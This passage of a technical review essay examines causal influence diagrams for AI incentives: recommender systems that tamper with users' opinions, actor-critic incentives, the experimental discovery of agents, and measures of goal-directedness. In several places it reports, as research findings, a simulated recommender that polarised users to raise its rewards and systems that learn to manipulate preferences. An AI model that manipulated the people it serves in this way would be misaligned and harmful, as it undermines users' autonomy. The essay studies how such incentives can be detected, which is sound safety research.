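Design choices reveal much less about users. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) starts with a diagram that follows the usual engineering set-up. At each step, the diagram has a recorded state (typically the user's recent clicks), a recommendation and a reward. It has no node for the user's opinions, so no analysis of it could find an incentive to change them.

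Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the missing node for hidden opinions, with an arrow from opinions to the next recorded state and another from each recommendation to later opinions. This creates a path from recommendations through opinions to reward. They claim only that recommendations might change opinions, and do not claim to know how.

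They also ran a simulation in which a standard learning algorithm consistently polarised users with its early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more reliably. The simulation assumed that recommendations could shift users' opinions, so it shows how a learner can exploit a causal arrow from recommendations to opinions, but not how strong that effect is in real people.

The same gap appears with human overseers. If a person's approval determines the reward, the designers know that approval counts, but they can't learn from their code what might sway the person. Researchers have found it difficult even to represent in a diagram an overseer who can override a system's actions. Kenton and colleagues redrew an earlier diagram of this kind because readers could have taken one of its arrows to mean that the system sees the override before it acts.

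*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) lists finding the causal graph as an unsolved difficulty. It says that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables, and that psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe.

### A recommender declared free of the incentive

Learned components cause a different problem, because designers choose how to train them but do not write the resulting rule. The best-known case is the repair that *Agent Incentives* proposes for its recommender. In the repaired diagram, utility is the number of predicted clicks, which depends only on the posts and the model of the user's original opinions. No arrow runs from the user's later opinions to predicted clicks, so Everitt and colleagues concluded that the system has no instrumental control incentive on later opinions.

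Whether that conclusion holds depends on where the click predictions come from. A comment on *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, a 2021 post by Armstrong and Gorman, describes a system that chooses five posts to show a user. The user sees a link to each post in turn and leaves the site the first time they don't click. Users have a 50% chance of clicking on any cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on a first panda post, but those who do become so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

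Now suppose that engineers train the click model in one of two ways. They could show each user a single post and assume that later posts do equally well, or they could use the logs of past users who saw whole sequences. The expected number of clicks follows from the chances in the example:

| Data for the click model | Five cat posts | Five panda posts | The system's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post per user | 0.97 | 0.66 | cats |
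| Logs of whole sequences | 0.97 | 2.00 | pandas |

Both rows have the same diagram. In the second row, the system picks pandas because panda posts change people's minds. If they did not, panda posts would have had 0.66 clicks in the logs, and the system would have picked cats.

Kenton and colleagues describe this with mechanism variables, which represent the rules for how variables depend on their causes. How opinions respond to posts affects the rule for predicting clicks, and that rule affects the trained policy. They take such a chain to mean that the system influences the user in a goal-directed way, since it would behave differently if users responded differently.

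The graph correctly has no arrow between later opinions and predicted clicks, because one user's later opinions do not affect the clicks that an already trained model predicts for that user. An analyst who repeated the analysis with other plausible arrows would have had no reason to add one there. The mistake was to conclude from the missing arrow that the way opinions change makes no difference to the system.

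Carey and colleagues, who proposed the repair, had warned that the click prediction must not include the effect of changed opinions, and suggested showing only one post to each user. *Agent Incentives* has a similar warning. But both papers state this condition only in the text, not in the diagram. A system that learns from one post per user also has far less data, which could make its recommendations much worse, according to the comment with the panda example.

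Farquhar and colleagues interpret the repair in a way that makes the diagram correct. They propose training a system on a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through a "delicate" part of the world, such as a user's preferences. To calculate it, the designer sets the preferences to values that the system's actions cannot affect. On this reading, the repair means learning a model of the user's preferences, freezing it and judging every post by the frozen model. The fifth panda post is then judged as if the user liked pandas no more than at the start, so five panda posts score only 0.66. Kenton and colleagues think that *Agent Incentives* probably meant something like this, and Everitt co-wrote all three papers.

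Nobody can observe how a user with unchanged opinions would react to the fifth panda post, because the first four have already changed the user's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single step, even experiments cannot determine these path-specific effects without further assumptions. Designers can calculate the effects in a simulation but have to approximate them for real users.

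Even a system with no incentive to change opinions may change them. In their post, Armstrong and Gorman consider a mobile game that matches new players with stronger opponents who carry expensive swords, so that the new players lose and buy the swords. The same repair would reward the matching system for purchases predicted from players' original rankings of the items. But matches also change how well players know the game. If that knowledge is correlated with the rankings, the system can learn to act as if it were manipulating the rankings.

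The researchers who made the repair agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable can still change it as a side effect. They renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make the distinction clearer. Farquhar and colleagues later saw such side effects in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Training on a path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

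### The actor and the critic

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised another objection in a private exchange, which Kenton and colleagues later described. It concerns actor-critic learning, a common design in which a system has two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each possible action would bring, and the actor chooses an action on the basis of those estimates. The action affects the state of the environment, which determines the reward. If Q(A) is the critic's estimate for the chosen action A, and R is the actual reward, the two parts have these utilities:

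actor: Q(A)

critic: −(R − Q(A))²

The actor does best by choosing the action with the highest estimate, and the critic does best by estimating accurately.

It seems reasonable to draw this system as a single agent, with the critic's estimates as the decision and their accuracy as the utility. In that diagram, no path from the decision to the utility passes through the state or the reward. The test therefore detects no instrumental control incentive on either, even though the system is meant to reach states with high rewards.

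Suppose one action gives a reward of 3 and another gives 5. The critic learns these numbers, and the actor then chooses the second action. If someone swapped the effects of the two actions, the critic would learn the new numbers and the actor would switch. Together, they select the action with the higher reward, although the critic's utility depends only on the accuracy of its estimates and the actor's depends only on those estimates.

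The mistake was to leave out the actor as a decision-maker. Kenton and colleagues give two correct diagrams. The detailed one shows the actor and critic as two agents, each with its own decision and utility. The test from *Agent Incentives* does not apply to this diagram because it allows only one decision, so researchers would need a new concept of incentive that captures the agents' combined influence. The simpler diagram leaves out the critic and treats the whole system as one agent, whose action affects the state and, through it, the reward. In that diagram the test finds both incentives.

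The recommender has much the same structure when its click model learns from logs. The click model is like a critic, because it estimates how well each sequence of posts will do, and the part that picks posts is like an actor. In both systems, the actor responds only to estimates, but those estimates come from training on what happened in the world. A diagram that treats the estimates as fixed, or leaves out the part that acts on them, can hide the link between the world and the choice.

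### When can an incentive diagram be trusted?

Kenton and colleagues admit that the recommender example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis", and they name six papers that had applied it, several by members of their own group. If one diagram fits two systems with different incentives, we cannot tell from the diagram alone which incentives a system has. The theorems are still correct, because they concern systems whose equations stay fixed while the policy varies, but it is uncertain whether a particular trained system is of that kind.

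One proposal is that analysts should trust an incentive diagram only if no mechanism variable, apart from those of the decisions, depends on any other mechanism variable. A hand-written reward formula normally meets this condition because it stays the same however users behave. A click model trained on logs of whole sequences fails it because a change in how opinions respond to posts would have changed the logs and therefore the model.

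Kenton and colleagues say that the condition is often reasonable, since researchers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent. But they also argue that this assumption fails when a mechanism is an agent's decision rule or influences one. They give sociological data and the data that learning agents generate during training as likely examples, and recommenders learn from this kind of data. The condition is therefore least safe for systems that learn from people, and the causal arrows in those systems are also the hardest to draw.

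For these systems, the analyst needs to know how each learned part was trained as well as what it takes as input. Designers' knowledge remains useful, since they can often find this out from their own records, but the standard diagram has no place to show how a part was trained. Kenton and colleagues suggest that diagrams with mechanism variables might support a more general incentive test that allows mechanisms to depend on each other, but they leave this to future work.

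## Can experiments reveal which parts of a system are agents?

The single-agent diagram of the actor-critic system was misleading because it assumed which part of the system made the decisions. Kenton and colleagues propose to identify agents by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the ideal size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

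The test for whether a system is an agent is to change what its actions lead to, let it learn about the change, and see whether it behaves differently. Kenton and colleagues turn this test into a procedure for constructing a game graph, a causal influence diagram that may contain several agents, from experimental results.

### A mouse on ice

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75 and is the opposite otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is D → X → U, but the same graph would fit a marble that a spring pushes to the right, so the graph alone doesn't show that D is a decision.

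Kenton and colleagues therefore add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable. Here rule_D is the mouse's policy, rule_X is the slipperiness p and rule_U is the cheese probability q. Unlike ordinary variables, mechanism variables can affect one another in a loop, as when two players each adapt to the other's strategy.

An experimenter can intervene on an ordinary variable, for example by carrying the mouse to the left square in a single round, which gives it no chance to adapt. To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter changes the ice or the usual place of the cheese in every round, so that the mouse can learn. The experimenter measures the mouse's policy by waiting until it has stopped learning and then recording its choices over many rounds.

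With the original settings, the chances of getting the cheese are

right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

so the mouse learns to go right. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two values swap and the mouse learns to go left. This reveals an arrow from rule_U to rule_D. If the experimenter instead leaves q at 0.9 and lowers p to 0.25, the values swap again, which reveals an arrow from rule_X to rule_D. These arrows run from consequences back to the choice, against the direction of the ordinary ones. An experimenter who did the same with the marble would find neither arrow, because the spring would keep pushing it to the right.

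### Telling ends from means

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. To detect this difference, the experimenter uses a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's rule so that it no longer depends on its ordinary causes. Suppose the intervention gives the mouse cheese half the time, wherever it ends up. Both choices then yield 0.5 whatever the value of p, so the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, and rule_X no longer influences rule_D.

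The influence of rule_U passes this test automatically, because U has no effects in the graph to cut off. It must also pass a second test, in which the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects. Suppose the ice carries the mouse to the right three times out of four, whatever the mouse chooses. Changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 still lowers the chance of cheese from 0.70 to 0.30, but the chance is the same for both choices, so the mouse keeps its policy. This confirms that the mouse had been responding to q because its choice affected its chance of getting cheese.

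An arrow from rule_W to rule_V is called terminal if it passes both tests:

- rule_V still responds to rule_W after the experimenter has removed W's effects on the variables it directly causes.
- rule_V no longer responds to rule_W after the experimenter has removed V's effects on the variables it directly causes.

The full procedure has three steps:

1. For each ordered pair of variables W and V, mechanisms included, fix all the other variables and change W. If the distribution of V changes under any setting of the others, draw an arrow from W to V. This is called leave-one-out discovery.
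2. Use structural mechanism interventions to find out which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.
3. For every terminal arrow from rule_W to rule_V, mark V as a decision and W as a utility. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them. Mark everything else as a chance variable and delete the mechanisms.

The mouse's graph has one terminal arrow, from rule_U to rule_D, so the procedure labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable. If no rule responds to any other, as with the marble, the procedure produces an ordinary causal graph without agents. It correctly finds two agents in the actor-critic system.

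Leave-one-out discovery avoids the problems that occupied the fairness researchers. Because the experimenter sets W and fixes everything else, a hidden common cause cannot create a false arrow, and the direction of each arrow is known. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments make finding the graph trivial. They contribute a way to identify agents from the graph.

### What the theorem assumes

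They prove that the procedure returns the correct game graph, including the division into agents, under five assumptions:

- Paths from decisions to utilities connect everything that belongs to one agent, and do not connect it to another agent. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility.
- Whatever rules the experimenter imposes, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation, given the policies of the others.
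- An agent that has several equally good policies always picks the same one, according to a fixed order of preference, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only the mechanisms of decisions have incoming terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can give each variable any deterministic rule that relates it to its direct causes.

The proof uses the same trick as the path test for incentives, in which each variable on the path from decision to utility copies the one before it. Reversing the last copying rule makes 0 the better choice instead of 1, so the agent switches, which reveals a terminal arrow.

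The theorem shows that experiments can recover a system's true division into decisions, utilities and chance variables, but it assumes that the system has one. It also assumes perfect optimisation, which is demanding because a badly trained system may not respond to a change that should affect its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions under which the procedure still finds a decision: the graph must include something the agent cares about, the available interventions must change the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to learn of them. Under these conditions, however, the procedure may also wrongly mark other variables as decisions.

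### The number of experiments

Kenton and colleagues don't say how many experiments leave-one-out discovery takes, but the number follows from the procedure. A graph with n ordinary variables has 2n variables once it includes the mechanisms. For each of them, the experimenter may have to try every combination of settings of the other 2n − 1. If each variable has only two settings, that makes

2n × 2^(2n−1) = n × 4ⁿ

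experiments in the worst case:

| Ordinary variables | Variables including mechanisms | Ordered pairs to test | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 192 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 | 5,120 |
| 10 | 20 | 380 | 10,485,760 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,560 | about 2.2 × 10¹³ |

Mechanisms usually have more than two settings. The mouse's position could follow its choice, reverse it, always be left or always be right, and the cheese rule also has four deterministic versions. With this many settings, even the mouse example can require up to 640 experiments, and labelling the arrows takes more. The experimenter can stop testing a pair as soon as a difference appears, so pairs with an arrow are often quick to test, but pairs without one need the full search. Other discovery algorithms need fewer experiments but make stronger assumptions.

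Experiments on mechanisms are also slow, because the system has to learn again each time. With a large neural network, that could mean a new training run for every setting. Kenton and colleagues think the approach is most promising where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. But an experiment in a simulation can't reveal an effect that the programmers left out. To run such an experiment on a recommender's real users, the experimenter would have to change how people's opinions respond to posts, which nobody can do at will.

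*Discovering Agents* leaves to future work the question of whether agents can be discovered from observational data. It also does not report running the procedure on measured data. Its examples are small systems for which the researchers work out what the experiments would show. Working through the experiments in this way can still correct a diagram, as it did for the actor-critic system, because the modeller has to ask how each part would respond to a change. But the answers come from the modeller's beliefs about the system, which may be as wrong as the original diagram.

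### Two agents taken for one, and one missed

Kenton and colleagues also describe two kinds of system in which the procedure fails because the assumption about paths does not hold.

In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences but can learn them only by watching what the person does. Because the person and the robot have the same utility, terminal arrows run from the rule for that utility to both policies. These arrows are correct, but in its final step the procedure mistakenly assigns all the decisions to a single agent. This hides the main feature of the game, which is that the person knows the preferences and the robot does not.

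*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives an example in which merging two agents with a shared utility can lead to wrong predictions. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. But if each agent assumed the other would adapt to its choice, both would choose 1, and a diagram with one agent would be accurate. So whether two agents with a shared utility act as one depends on how each reasons about the other.

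Jørgensen and colleagues offer a test for when a group does act as one agent. It uses causal abstraction, the study of when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. Let V be the variables of the detailed model and V* those of the simple one. A function τ translates values from the detailed model to the simple one, and ω translates interventions on mechanisms. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

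P(τ(V) | intervention y) = P(V* | intervention ω(y))

In a valid summary, intervening on the individuals and then summarising the result gives the same distribution as intervening on the summary. A group is a collective agent if, in a valid summary, its joint decision responds rationally to some utility. The definition also requires that the group's behaviour changes in some circumstances, because a utility that never varies would make anything an agent. By this test, the actor-critic system is a single agent that pursues reward, which Kenton and colleagues had suggested but not proved.

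Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. Citizens gained from their own country's pollution up to a point and lost from the world's total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the result from a model in which each country was one agent. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that assumed no change:

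| How each country decides | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising the sum of citizens' utilities | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The good result in the top row was guaranteed, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same mathematical form as the utility the model assigns to a country. The median vote is a better test, and the agent model removed 89% of the error there. When a random citizen decided, treating the country as an agent was worse than assuming nothing changed. How much a group acts as one agent can thus depend on its decision rules, even if its members stay the same.

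The paper suggests using the test on groups of language models, for example to check whether two systems debating in front of a human judge are secretly cooperating, but it reports no such experiment.

The procedure can also miss an agent altogether, when the agent's decision affects its own utility only through someone else's policy. For example, a restaurant decides each day how fresh its fish should be, and earns money from guests who book in advance. On any given day, fresher fish cannot increase its income, because the guests have already booked. But a policy of serving fresh fish makes guests more willing to book.

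The ordinary graph has no path from the freshness of the fish to the restaurant's income. The restaurant's policy influences the guests' policy, which affects their bookings and therefore the income. Leave-one-out discovery holds the guests' policy fixed while it tests the restaurant, so it misses this influence and labels both the fish and the income as chance variables. Kenton and colleagues ask which learning systems would come to influence their utility in this way, and how to extend the procedure to find them. Until someone answers these questions, the procedure may overlook a system that increases its utility by shaping how others respond to it.

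### Is a trained policy an agent?

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process counts as an agent, as with the grade predictor that a university keeps retraining. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, the policy will usually behave as before even if the environment changes, so it generally does not count as an agent.

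This answer is reasonable if the question is which goals a training process is likely to instil, and simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. It is less helpful to someone who has to deal with the finished system, because a frozen policy that learned to polarise users will keep polarising them whether or not it counts as an agent.

Language models complicate the matter because their parameters are normally fixed during use, but their behaviour still depends on the conversation. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) adopt an informal version of the definition and treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the better it can generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. In their view, a thermostat cannot adapt, a language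 model can adapt to its context without changing its parameters, and a human can also reflect on how to learn.

An experimenter could therefore tell a frozen language model that a command now has the opposite effect, and see whether it changes its plan. This would take far fewer resources than retraining. However, it is unclear whether a changed plan would satisfy Kenton and colleagues' definition, because the announcement could count either as a change in a mechanism or as an ordinary observation to which the model applies the same policy.

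An earlier method, from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), gives a different answer for frozen policies. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to treat something as an agent when doing so helps to predict it. One of the paper's examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network maps positions to moves, and a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of numbers. "It wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description, which is a reason to treat the network as an agent even though nothing in it adapts.

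Their method compares two kinds of explanation. A device follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent pursues a goal, with occasional mistakes. If both kinds are equally likely at the start,

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations covered every rule that depends on the last move and the cell in front, which makes about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The agent explanations had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The table gives −ln P(behaviour | explanation), so lower numbers mean a better explanation:

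| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| The same, if agents may change goals | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

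For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle that changes direction halfway is classified as a device if agents must keep the same goal, and as an agent if they may switch goals. The result therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the result as a subjective probability.

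Kenton and colleagues read this as a definition by compression, in which an agent is something whose behaviour becomes much shorter to describe once its goal is known. They object that if a system makes a single choice between left and right, the description of its behaviour is already too short for any goal to compress, so the method cannot recognise the mouse as an agent. They also object that the method considers only what the system actually does, so it may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. Both objections are sound, but Orseau and colleagues do not need to experiment on a system's mechanisms. They can judge the system by watching it, once they have a model of the environment and a list of goals.

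### Goal-directedness by degrees

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to Dennett's idea and criticises *Discovering Agents*, with which it shares two authors, MacDermott and Tom Everitt. Its main criticism is that the earlier paper doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Suppose a mouse sees where the cheese is and runs towards it. The procedure finds an agent if the modeller labels the cheese's position a mechanism, but not if the modeller treats it as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, even though the causal relationships are the same. The paper also objects that the procedure gives only a yes or no answer, and that it is theoretical and can't be applied in practice.

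Their alternative asks how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. For each level of expected utility that a system could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a range of predictions, from an incompetent pursuer of the goal to a perfect one. The score uses whichever of these policies, π′, best predicts the actual policy π:

score = max over π′ of E_π[log π′(D | observations) − log(1 / number of options)]

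If the mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

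A system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. Analysts also don't need to know the exact goal. For example, if they suspect a recommender of trying to influence users' preferences but don't know in which direction, they can search over all utilities that depend on those preferences.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal while wind pushes it towards a cliff. The agent's score for the true goal fell from 2.4 to almost zero as the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%. In another test, with optimal agents, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. But when they searched over possible goals, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agents always went to the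 nearest goal squares and so looked as if they were strongly pursuing just those.

The measure is worse than the experiments of Kenton and colleagues at telling ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a target only through another variable, the system scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards that variable as towards the target. In the ice example, the mouse's choice affects the cheese only through the mouse's position. The mouse would therefore score at least as high for its position as for the cheese, whereas terminal arrows show that it wants only the cheese.

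The score also reflects behaviour only in the situations a system usually encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate true goals from goals that only fit the usual circumstances, but they leave this to future work. Their measure does not need an explicit causal graph, so hidden confounders are not a problem. But analysts must be able to run different policies in the environment, so observational data alone are not enough here either.

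Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute. It is based on whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that give rewards in only a few situations. They tested it in toy environments and discussed how to extend it to language models.

Researchers have since measured goal-directedness in trained language models directly. A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it fails to use it, so *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has. It tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The definition will probably remain useful for longer than this result, because the models tested are now well over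 a year old.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, because it tests how a language model agent responds to changes in its environment. The researchers first tested the agent's capabilities. They then found that its behaviour was robust to changes in the environment that did not make the task harder, and to having to reach intermediate goals. But it was sensitive to the task's difficulty and to goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task. The researchers also examined whether the model's internal activations contained information about the goal, which behaviour alone cannot show.

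*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either by observing behaviour or by searching for goals inside the model. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting systems. The results above support part of this argument. Whether the triangle on the grid is an agent or a device depends on which goals the observer allows, and both the score of MacDermott and colleagues and the labels of Kenton and colleagues depend on which variables the modeller includes.

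But safety analysts can often ask a more specific question than whether a system is an agent, such as whether a recommender would learn to choose different posts if posts no longer changed people's opinions. Once they have specified the change and how the system learns about it, the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone calls the recommender an agent, though the experiment is still hard to run.

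## What does behaviour reveal about an agent's own causal model?

When nobody can run the experiment, an analyst may try to predict its result from how the system has behaved so far. That prediction depends on the causal graph the system acts on, which may differ from the true one. A recommender that has learned which posts get clicks behaves as if it had a causal model of its users. Two recommenders with different models can behave identically until something about their users changes.

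In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far a competent system's past behaviour narrows down what it could do in a new environment. They assume that a structural causal model can represent how the system makes its choices, but make no claim about what is physically inside the system. They define a belief as anything this model implies, such as an 80% chance of recovery after a certain treatment.

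### Grounding and the preference gap

A system is grounded in an environment if its internal model gives the right probabilities for whatever follows each of its decisions there:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

V stands for all the variables, P_d is their actual distribution when the system takes decision d, and the hat marks the internal model. Grounding is an assumption, and it is most plausible for a system that learned by trial and error in that same environment. The observer must also have data on every decision, so the system has to try each one occasionally.

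Now suppose that the environment changes and the system knows how. The preference gap between two decisions is

Δ = E[Y | new environment, d, c] − E[Y | new environment, d*, c]

where Y is utility on a scale from 0 to 1, c is what the system observes, and both averages come from the internal model. If Δ is positive, the system prefers d to d*. The observer doesn't know the internal model, and so looks for the smallest Δ in any model that fits the behaviour. If even the smallest is above zero, the system will not choose d*.

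Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. Weak predictability is enough for some safety purposes, as long as the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

### Two models of the same patients

In their main example, a medical system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, and on a hidden variable with five equally common values, which we can think of as five types of patient. The system is grounded, so it has the right recovery rates: 40% on treatment 0 and 60% on treatment 1. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. Two internal models disagree about what would happen:

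| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovers normally on | With pressure fixed at 1, model A | With pressure fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | treatment 1 only | treatment 1 only | treatment 1 only |
| 2 | 0 | treatment 1 only | neither | treatment 0 only |
| 3 | 0 | treatment 0 only | treatment 1 only | treatment 0 only |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | treatment 1 only | treatment 0 only |

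The models agree on everything that happens without the second drug, so they predict the same data. The drug makes no difference to types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is 1 anyway. For the other three types, there are no observations at a pressure of 1, and the models assume different outcomes. With the drug, 80% of patients recover on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0 in model A, compared with 40% and 80% in model B. An observer who sees the system treat patients only without the drug can't tell which treatment it would choose with the drug, however many patients it treats.

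Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision d* when an intervention fixes some variables Z at the values z. For each decision, let r be the share of training cases in which Z already had those values and the system observed c, and let m be the average utility in those cases. Let u be the share of cases in which Z had some other value, so that nobody saw what z would have done. The observer can rule out d* if there is another decision d for which

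m_d × r_d / (r_d + u_d) > (m_d* × r_d* + u_d*) / (r_d* + u_d*)

The left side is the lowest expected utility that d could have in the internal model, and the right side is the highest that d* could have. The left side minus the right is the smallest preference gap. If the system observes nothing before it decides, as in the medical example, both denominators are 1. The formula then counts every unseen case as a failure for d and a success for d*.

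A blood pressure of 1 occurs together with recovery in 40% of patients on treatment 1 and 20% of patients on treatment 0, and 60% of patients have the other blood pressure. The smallest preference gaps are therefore

treatment 1 over treatment 0: 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

treatment 0 over treatment 1: 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

Neither bound is positive, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Behaviour still gives some information, since without it both bounds would be −1. Model B reaches the first bound exactly.

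The condition is hard to meet. At a blood pressure of 1, everybody recovers on treatment 1 and half recover on treatment 0. Even with such a large difference, an observer could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two-thirds of patients had that blood pressure during training. If half or fewer had it, no difference in recovery rates would be large enough.

### What loosens and tightens the bounds

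Real systems are unlikely to have every probability exactly right. Bellot and colleagues therefore allow the internal model to be slightly wrong. They try a total variation distance of 0.1, so the probability of any event may be off by at most 0.1. Sampling distributions within this distance gives minimum gaps of −0.55 and −0.88, but sampling can miss the worst case. The formula gives the exact minima, which are −0.6 and −0.9.

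The system may also have learned a different goal from the one it was trained on. If at least 90% of patients who recover by the official measure also recover by the system's own measure, the guaranteed bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. With no known link between the two measures, both bounds fall to −1.

An unspecified shift is much worse. Suppose the system learns that the process behind blood pressure has changed, but not how. By Theorem 3, the observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the past behaviour was. For example, the change might give every patient the blood pressure they did not have before. The training data contain no patient in that condition, so everybody could recover only on treatment 1 in one internal model and only on treatment 0 in another. The preference gap can therefore be anything from −1 to 1.

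Partial information about the shift helps a little. Suppose the hospital serves an older population, and both the observer and the system know that 90% of these patients have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training. For patients with that pressure, the guaranteed bounds are −0.55 and −1. If the figure is 100%, the shift amounts to fixing the pressure, and the bounds return to −0.4 and −0.8.

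Observing the system in more environments helps more, provided that the system is grounded in those environments too. Suppose a shift will fix both blood pressure and diet, and only 30% of patients in the original data had the required combination. The possible preference gaps then cover a range of 1.4, twice the 70% share of patients without that combination. If the system also trained in a trial that fixed diet, and 60% of patients in that trial had the required blood pressure, the range shrinks to 0.8. Theorem 2 combines the best bounds from each environment, and Bellot and colleagues prove that the combined bound is never looser than the bound from the original environment alone.

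Assumptions about the causal graph can narrow the range further. If blood pressure and recovery share no hidden cause, the recovery rate among patients who already had a pressure of 1 is the rate we would see if everyone's pressure were set to 1. The preference gap is then exactly 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the system will choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that one measured variable accounts for the confounding, and still get tighter bounds than behaviour alone gives.

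But such an assumption has to hold in the system's model. A fairness auditor who knows that two variables share no hidden cause can use that fact directly, while someone predicting a system's choices also needs a reason to think that the system's model includes it, for example because the designers built it in.

### Fairness and harm according to the agent

Bellot and colleagues apply the same reasoning to fairness. Let A be a protected attribute with two values, a the value a person has and a′ the other one. For a decision d and observations c, they define the counterfactual fairness gap as

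gap(d, c) = E[Y(A := a′) | a, c] − E[Y | a, c]

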